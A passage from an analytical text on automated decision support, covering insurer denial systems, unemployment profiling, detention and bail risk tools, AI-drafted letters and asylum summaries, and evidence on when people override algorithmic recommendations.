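Investigations of American health insurers offer more evidence about how much time reviewers spend. In March 2023, the newsroom ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. Where they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

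At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. The company's doctors could therefore hardly have given every claim a real review unless it hired many more of them or sent them fewer claims. Reviewers had time to check almost nothing, as with the reported 20 seconds per target in Gaza, but these times don't show how many of the results were wrong.

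Signing in batches also makes disagreeing take more work than agreeing, even without a written rule that favours agreement. A doctor who agrees with the system can sign 50 denials together. To disagree with one, she has to open the file, and if that takes five minutes, that single claim takes 30 times as long as signing the whole batch. She also has no reason to pick one claim over another if she sees only a list of mismatched codes.

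Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and procedures, and that it doesn't deny anybody care because patients have already had the treatment. This defence has some merit, because software can consistently check whether two codes match, and a doctor's judgement adds little if that is the only question. But patients may have to pay the bill, and a mismatch doesn't prove that a test was unnecessary. ProPublica described a man whose doctor had ordered a vitamin D test out of concern about his bones. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and an outside reviewer later overturned the decision.

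ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. The other 285,000 would stand whether they were right or wrong, so the company would learn little about the doctors' error rate from appeals.

A class action in California accused Cigna of denying insurance claims without the medical review its policies promised. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed parts of the suit and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't settle how Cigna's doctors had worked.

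Speed targets can have similar effects without an algorithm. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told ProPublica in 2024 that the company tracked how quickly its doctors handled cases and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Nurses had already recommended a decision in many of her cases, and she said she kept finding errors when she checked their work. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. Cigna said it doesn't let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews.

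A speed target favours acceptance only if accepting is faster than rejecting. Day said she could sign a prepared denial at once, whereas challenging it meant going through the records. If rejecting took less time, the same target would encourage staff to reject too many recommendations.

### A target for agreeing with the prediction

Managers at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, allegedly went further and set a target for agreement with its tool, nH Predict. The company managed nursing home and rehabilitation care after hospital stays for older patients with private insurance plans under Medicare, the US public health scheme for older people. nH Predict compared each patient with about six million earlier ones and estimated how long the patient would stay in care after leaving hospital.

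STAT, a health news outlet, reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to documents and former staff.

For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% limit allows less than five extra hours, so a single extra day would break it. An employee has slightly more freedom if managers apply the target to her average. If she has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, the total is 1,000 days, and the target allows ten extra days. She could keep one very sick patient ten days longer than predicted, but any other extension would then require another patient to leave earlier than predicted. Under the 3% target, she would have had 30 extra days.

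This differs from Marta's form, which takes her the same forty-five minutes for each rejection. Under the target, the first few extra days have no consequences for the employee, but the next one may put her job at risk, even if her evidence about that patient is just as strong as her evidence about the first. If the tool's predicted stays were 5% too short on average, she could meet the 1% target only by sending patients home too soon.

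UnitedHealth called nH Predict a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need. It said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions, and that doctors decide whether to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. The doctor who signs a denial may be a different person from the employee with the target. But the target can still affect the decision if that employee decides when to send a case to the doctor and prepares it with the predicted date in mind.

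A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleged that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these denials, and called this the tool's error rate. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If two of every 1,000 people with a denial appeal and about 90% of them win, the appeals reveal about two mistakes and leave the other 998 denials untested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90% and still be high.

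A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of the same group, had denied 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the allegation that the company was cutting stays, but the figures cover only requests for advance approval and don't show how much of it came from nH Predict or the staff target.

In February 2025, the Minnesota court dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law took precedence over the state-law claims. It let two contract claims proceed, which depended on whether UnitedHealth had promised patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Records of how often staff went past the predicted date, and what happened to those staff afterwards, would be the best evidence on whether the target worked as STAT described.

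### Profiles of the unemployed in Poland

Poland provides a rare published figure for how often officials changed a system's results. From 2014, clerks in its job centres asked each unemployed person 24 questions and entered the answers in a computer. The software assigned each person one of three profiles, based on how far they seemed to be from finding work and how ready they were to take a job. The profile determined what help they could get. People in the third group, rated furthest from work, could get much less of the ordinary support.

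The government described the software as an aid, and clerks could change the profile. They changed it in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures discussed in research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Accounts of the system mention clerks who lacked time to consider the result, feared trouble with their supervisors or believed the computer was objective. These causes would need different remedies, but the 0.58% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

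The clerks may also have had little reason to disagree in many cases. They had asked the questions themselves, so they and the software mostly had the same information about the person. The figure could miss some disagreement. A clerk who thought the third profile was wrong could record a borderline answer differently to get the second profile instead, and the computer would show no override. She might find this easier than openly changing the result.

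Even so, 0.58% is very low for a tool that sorted people with such varied problems into three groups. In Kentucky, where judges had to give only a few words of explanation by phone, they departed from the law's bail recommendation in more than half the cases where it applied. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges had far more status and following the recommendation meant changing an established practice. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had regulated the profiling improperly, and the government abolished it in 2019.

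### A US detention tool that stopped recommending release

A change to the tool can also mean that a decision which once followed its advice now goes against it. In 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a nationwide tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. An officer entered information about an arrested person, and the software rated the risk that the person would endanger the public or fail to appear. It then either recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor. ICE staff made the final decision and could depart from the recommendation.

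Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the tool the year before so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. Officers could still release people, but they no longer had the software's support in cases where it would once have recommended release. Hausman found that releases fell by half after this change.

The drop appears to have been much sharper in New York. In a 2020 lawsuit, civil liberties lawyers reported that ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk from 2013 to June 2017, but 3% from June 2017 to September 2019. Both groups were rated low-risk, so a change in predicted danger can't explain the drop.

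However, the change in officers' decisions can't be attributed entirely to the missing recommendation. President Trump had ordered the detention of more immigrants in January 2017, and that order alone may have changed their decisions. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person in New York now had to act against her agency's policy and without a recommendation from the tool.

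## What changes when the system also drafts the reasons

Caseworkers who use IPIC have to write reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Marta's software writes the reasons for accepting one, in a finished letter and a file note. These drafts can save a lot of work, but mostly for people who agree with them.

### How a draft changes the cost of each choice

Suppose Marta's office has no drafting software, and she must write to the claimant whether she suspends the payments or continues them. Either letter takes 4 points of effort. The office then buys software that writes the suspension letter. Reading and signing that letter takes half a point, but continuing the payments still takes 4 because she has to write the letter herself.

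If a correct decision is again worth 10 points more to her than a wrong one, the earlier formula, ½ + (k − m)/2V, gives these results:

| Situation | Effort to accept | Effort to reject | How likely an error must be before she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Draft supports the recommendation | 0.5 | 4 | 67.5% |
| She must also answer the draft's points | 0.5 | 5 | 72.5% |

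In the second row, rejecting takes no more work than before. The software has only made accepting easier, so the managers who bought it may see it purely as a way to save time.

Marta can also edit the draft. Changing a date takes seconds, but changing the conclusion means replacing nearly every sentence that supports it. If she has doubts, she may correct the details and leave the conclusion alone.

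Careful editing can also use up the time that the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. In a Kyoto trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average than those who started from scratch. The trial included only 17 doctors, so the true effect could be anything from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. Referrals took longer with the drafts. An office that expects large savings may get them only if its staff check less carefully.

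### Facts that never reach the page

The facts in Ms Daly's letter are correct, so Marta could check every sentence and find nothing to change unless she knew about the leak.

*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the editor has to notice that something is missing.

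*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found a hint of the same problem in real messages. The researchers ran automated error checks on 1,570 drafted replies, of which clinicians had used 132. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts that didn't answer the question or contained another patient's data. But the drafts they used were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fail to direct a patient to more urgent care. That difference amounts to one or two of the 132 messages, so it could easily be chance.

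### What an auditor can learn from the file

Written reasons tell the person affected why an official made a decision. They are also evidence that the official thought about the case, because writing them takes some thought. That evidence is weaker when the system drafts the reasons. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of health workers who use AI for their records, observes that the AI's output is fluent whether or not it is correct.

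Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, 800 carefully and 200 carelessly. Without drafts from the system, 90% of the careful decisions and 30% of the careless ones come with convincing reasons. That leaves 220 decisions with unconvincing reasons, and 140 of them are careless. An auditor who reads only the reasons can therefore find most of the careless decisions by picking out the unconvincing ones.

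Now suppose software drafts the reasons, and 95% of files look convincing however the official reached the decision. Only 50 files look thin, and ten of those record careless decisions, so the auditor would do equally well by choosing files at random. The other 190 careless decisions look just like the careful ones. Supervisors and courts face the same difficulty if they see only the written reasons.

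Rejections may look worse than acceptances. An official who discards the system's polished draft and types a few lines of her own leaves a shorter, rougher record, although she may have thought harder about the case.

Reasons written by people were never a perfect guide either. Officials used standard paragraphs long before language models existed, and people often reach a decision first and look for reasons afterwards. A clear draft can also help the person affected. If the letter mentions water use, Ms Daly knows to send proof of the leak. The damage is greatest when nobody outside the office can add what the draft left out.

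### AI summaries in British asylum cases

The Home Office has two AI tools that write text for officials who decide asylum claims. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises government information about conditions in the claimant's country.

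The official still decides whether to grant asylum, but both tools influence her decision because a summary affects which facts she has in mind when she makes it. Neither tool formally recommends an outcome or gives her a finished letter to sign. An omission could favour either outcome, since the summary might leave out a threat that makes the claimant's fear credible or a contradiction that makes it doubtful.

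The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools held between May and December 2024. Officials using Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Asylum Policy Search (APS) saved 37 minutes of research per case. Officials logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the participating units because they were available, so savings elsewhere may differ.

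Technical specialists checked every ACS summary before officials saw any, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were still not fully confident in the remaining summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

The Home Office found no sign that either tool had made decisions better or worse in the sample it checked. For ACS, the finding covers only cases whose summaries specialists had already approved. The pilot can't show whether officials would notice a faulty summary, because specialists removed the ones they found before officials saw them.

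That gap mattered more once the tools were more widely used. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that the Home Office was using both tools in every asylum decision. The digital rights group also reported that sampling had found a higher error rate for ACS than the pilot had, and that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Even at the pilot's 9% error rate, 10,000 summaries would include 900 faulty ones. Experts who checked 30 at random would find about three, and officials would have to notice the rest.

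The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reported that Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tools. The group had also commissioned a legal opinion, published in 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* objects that the tools write new text instead of pointing officials to passages in the original. Without references, officials can't easily check a summary, and claimants can't correct it because they never see it. The opinion concludes that faulty summaries could lead to serious errors of fact, and that keeping claimants uninformed is likely to be unlawful. It relies on public information about the tools, and no court has endorsed its conclusions.

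The lawyers also doubt that officials can save so much time if they must read the whole transcript to check the summary. But the official may not have conducted the interview, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher that explained the basis of the claim, so it might help her read the transcript faster. For many transcripts, forty-nine minutes is enough for one full reading, but an official could also spend that time reading half the transcript closely and trust the summary for the rest. Records of which pages officials opened would help show which they did.

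The government has good reasons to want such tools. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for an initial asylum decision. An official tired after 50 pages can miss a crucial sentence, and even the Open Rights Group opinion accepts that reducing mental effort could improve decisions. None of the officials interviewed about ACS in the pilot felt it had influenced their decisions, although people may not notice when a summary affects what they look for. In October 2026, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises the interview.

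These claims are hard for outsiders to test. In June 2026, the ICO ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the department could withhold requested information about its evaluation of the pilots. According to Bot Mutiny, the borders inspectorate had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one tool "varied", and has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it plans next year's inspections.

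A planning tool in early testing at three English councils is more like Marta's. It summarises householder applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*. A qualified officer must review and approve each assessment. The officer therefore starts with a proposed conclusion, which ACS and APS don't provide.

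If the Home Office refuses asylum, the claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, but the judge may use AI summaries too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges can use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence, list the disputed issues and fill in decision templates, although their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis. They can also use it to compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and look for omissions. This could catch a fact the decision overlooked, but only if the summary contains it.

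### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors' replies to patients show more directly how a draft changes what people write, because researchers can compare replies edited from a draft with replies the same doctors wrote on their own. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer specialists in Boston to answer messages from invented patients. Each doctor answered 26 messages unaided, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send.

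The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies covered much the same topics as the drafts and differed significantly from the doctors' own replies. When writing on their own, doctors were more likely to tell patients to come in for an examination or to say what they would do next. The drafts contained more general education and advice on self-care.

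These differences could affect patients' safety. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

Doctors also agreed with each other more after they saw the drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 for the doctors' own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. The doctors may have agreed more because they all started from the same assessment. If the drafts were good, the higher agreement could still mean more reliable care. Chen and colleagues ask how far the language model is supporting the doctors' decisions and how far it is making them.

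The instructions probably made the edited replies more like the drafts. A doctor could accept a reply she wouldn't have written herself, and she had no reason to delete harmless advice. The researchers also compared the topics the replies covered, but that comparison doesn't show how often dangerous passages remained after editing.

Hospitals that have introduced AI-drafted replies to patient messages report mixed results. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at one hospital used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of it appeared in the final reply. They spent less time writing those replies but more time reading before they acted, so they saved no time overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used the drafts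 infrequently and nearly always edited them before sending.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that doctors also substantially rewrite AI notes of consultations, including names and medication doses. This may be easier for them than for Marta because they were in the room and remember what the patient told them, while she has no such memory of Ms Daly's flat.

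The way people edit can matter too. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing their own answers, editing AI drafts directly or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations rather than correcting mistakes.

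### Reasons and moral judgements

A drafted reason can also change what the reader believes. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* with 165 participants and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. Another group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI. One heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral views.

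On the researchers' conformity index, a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with AI that gave none. People conformed significantly less to the unexplained AI than to either of the others. The gap of 0.11 between the explained AI and the human majority was not significant, but its margin of error is about 0.3, so the experiment can't rule out that the human majority was considerably more persuasive.

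People's private answers suggest that the two kinds of influence work differently. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote on an individual form, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard AI reasons. The human majority seems to have changed what many people were willing to say aloud, while the AI's reasons may have changed what people thought. If drafted reasons work the same way, an official could sign them in good faith without realising how much they had influenced her.

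This evidence is tentative because Venerina and colleagues describe their index confusingly. The baseline came from the control group, which faced no pressure, yet they count closeness to that baseline as greater conformity. Taken literally, their description would give the most independent people the highest conformity scores. The experiment also used a set of recordings as its "AI" and didn't compare good reasons with bad ones.

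### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations didn't make people more accurate in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, but they have helped in other tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Holstein and colleagues' model would predict this pattern.

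However, reasons that are easy to read don't by themselves lead to better judgments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had people judge factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages retrieved by a search system. People given explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than with the retrieved passages.

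An explanation therefore seems to help most when people can easily test the answer against something other than the AI's own words. Anyone can trace a proposed path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but there is no such test for a sentence about ethical principles. Marta can easily confirm Ms Daly's water use, but she still won't know whether a second adult or a leaking pipe caused it.

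The Open Rights Group opinion suggests a tool that would index or label an asylum transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. The official could check each reference in seconds, but she would still have to read the rest of the transcript to find any relevant passage the tool had not labelled.

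## When people reject recommendations anyway, and whether that improves decisions

American judges routinely set aside the advice of risk assessment tools, and hospital doctors dismiss many of the safety warnings that appear when they prescribe a drug. If rejecting a recommendation were so difficult, people should rarely do it, so these cases are a serious objection to the idea that recommendation pipelines take decisions away from the people who sign them. Critics of human discretion add that rejections often make decisions worse, in which case discouraging them might be a good thing.

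### Judges who returned to old habits

Judges in Kentucky became more lenient about bail after the 2011 reform, but the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

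The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while some did so for more than 70% and others for almost nobody. A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson attributed this to judges reading "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones.

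In 2002, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that identified the quarter of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them to probation, a community sanction or a shorter jail term. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have increased diversions by up to 25%, but the diversion rate fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Some judges may have had few alternatives to jail, but rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

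An unchanged average incarceration rate can hide changes in who goes to jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia's judges responded to the tool, but that it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In their 2019 working paper of the same name, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

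Interviews and courtroom observation help explain this resistance. Angèle Christin reported in 2017 that staff in American criminal courts ignored risk scores, manipulated them or openly criticised them. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions, notes that the officers who administer the assessments can also override them. A judge may therefore reject a recommendation that an officer has already changed.

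New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac note that New Jersey's judges were appointed by governors who supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges had to win elections. The reform also changed much else about bail in New Jersey, so this comparison can't show how much the judges' incentives mattered.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

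In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined which cases came with a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Unlike a before-and-after comparison, the trial could therefore show what judges would have decided without the tool. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, with no payment required.

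In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. Otherwise the judge got neither. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the decisions in 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from those cases.

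| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| All cases given cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

*Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of risk tools in criminal courts, reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed it 70% of the time. That figure fits the cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation. Judges would have made most of the same decisions anyway, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The last row of the table barely changes because some people got cash bail who otherwise wouldn't have, while others avoided it.

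Accuracy was harder to measure, because nobody can observe whether someone who got cash bail would have returned to court on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem: the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Random assignment offers a way around it. Suppose a decision is wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who misses court, or cash bail to someone who would have appeared without it. Let g be the share of people who would appear if they all got signature bonds. Then:

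error rate = (signature bond, missed court) + g − (signature bond, appeared)

The last two terms give the share of people who got cash bail needlessly. Nobody knows g, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. In Imai and colleagues' data, 23.1% of people in the group without the PSA got a signature bond and missed court, and 51.6% got one and appeared. With the PSA, the shares were 23.3% and 51.1%. The error rates were therefore g − 28.5 without the PSA and g − 27.7 with it, a gap of 0.8 percentage points that could easily be due to chance.

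Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that never rejecting its recommendations would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing studies give no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools. This may not extend to people like Marta, because judges have high status, hear from lawyers on both sides and can reject a risk score with a few words.

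### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Doctors can typically dismiss an alert with a click or a short reason. The default is also to carry on with the drug the doctor has already chosen, whereas in Marta's case the default is suspension.

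Ease of dismissal can't be the whole explanation for overrides, because many alerts should be dismissed. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts in outpatient care in 2014. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides in a sample to be appropriate. The appropriate share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function. Poor alerts may also lead to bad overrides, since a doctor who is used to dismissing useless allergy warnings may also dismiss a useful warning about a patient's kidneys.

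In a 2010 trial with 1,981 clinicians, Strom and colleagues tested what happens when an alert is hard to dismiss. Some of them saw an alert that almost entirely blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. These clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% for those without the block. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients whose doctors had good reason to order both drugs.

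### Distrust of algorithms

People may also reject good advice because they distrust its source. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

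Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, so people don't reject recommendations out of a general dislike of algorithms. Officials might therefore trust the software too much if they have never seen it fail and too little if they remember a few bad mistakes.

Professionals can also underuse good predictions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

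### Measuring the quality of bail overrides

Frequent rejection protects defendants only if judges reject the right recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

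A judge might reject a recommendation because she wants to release more people than the tool does, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number, starting with the lowest scores

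Misconduct means missing court or being arrested for a new offence. If Δ is positive, the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but chose a different release rate would have a Δ of zero.

The misconduct rate that would result from following the algorithm is hard to measure because judges detained some of the defendants it would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimated it by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released almost everyone and others far fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate what share would have misbehaved if everyone below the score had been released.

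The estimated misbehavior rate was 13.8% for defendants the tool recommended releasing. If a judge released the same share of all defendants and 16% of those released misbehaved, her Δ would be 2.2 percentage points (16% minus 13.8%).

On average, Δ was 2.4 points, which means about 15% more misconduct than necessary. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 90% figure describes judges, so it doesn't mean nine in ten overrides were mistakes. When the researchers changed their methods, most estimates stayed between 85% and 98%. The 90% figure also appears in the abstract of the published version.

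The draft also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this estimate is less secure because it depends on what counts as release. When the researchers counted only release without money bail, the share fell to 8%. Many of the apparent mistakes may therefore have come from misjudging who could afford bail. For example, a judge might set bail at $5,000 expecting a dangerous defendant to stay in jail, but the defendant's family finds the money.

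The better judges rejected recommendations about as often as the others and treated the facts on the tool's report in much the same way, but they seem to have been better at using facts the tool lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise later evidence that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances, while the others were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. It was also mainly the weaker judges who became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

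It would be hard to pick the better judges in advance. Experience, party and legal training did not predict performance, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

These results seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where the judge did better than the tool. Part of the reason may be that the studies measured performance differently. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the extra harshness as error, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate constant. The PSA could therefore rank people well and still recommend cash bail too readily. The tools and judges also differed between the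 two places.

Evidence from other fields is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova in which workers on a child-maltreatment hotline were more likely to override a risk score when the software had calculated it incorrectly, which is what an organisation would want from human review.

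### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g), enough to lift an average performer above about 70% of those working without help. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

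The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar gap of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in that analysis, the combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. This suggests that people who were good at the task could also tell when to take advice. The 2026 analysis gives this less support, because people who were already better than the AI gained little from it.

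The negative result is a reason not to assume that human review always improves on a good system, but it doesn't show that an office should remove its reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the human-AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in the same experiment, but an office has to decide before it knows which will do better. Their 2026 analysis also excludes simple predictive models, such as most bail tools. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples.

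The experiments also varied widely. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain this. Marta and her software, by contrast, both answer the same question, whether Ms Daly has an undeclared partner.

### Why frequent rejection and strong influence can coexist

Albright found that the recommendation in Kentucky increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases, although judges still rejected it more often than not. Angelova and colleagues similarly found that judges released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining, but that the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The risk score on the judge's report changed at the same point, so the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

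In Wisconsin, the judge would have disagreed with the PSA in about 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation reduced this by 5.6 percentage points, a net change in nearly a fifth of those cases. The judge probably felt surer about the rest.

High override rates also come mostly from places where recommendations are easy to reject. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to reject one, Wisconsin's judge could ignore a printout, and hospital doctors usually need a click or two. Their behaviour doesn't show that Marta would resist as often. Strom and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence that difficulty matters, because it compared clinicians randomly assigned to face the block or not.

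### Which rejections a cost prevents

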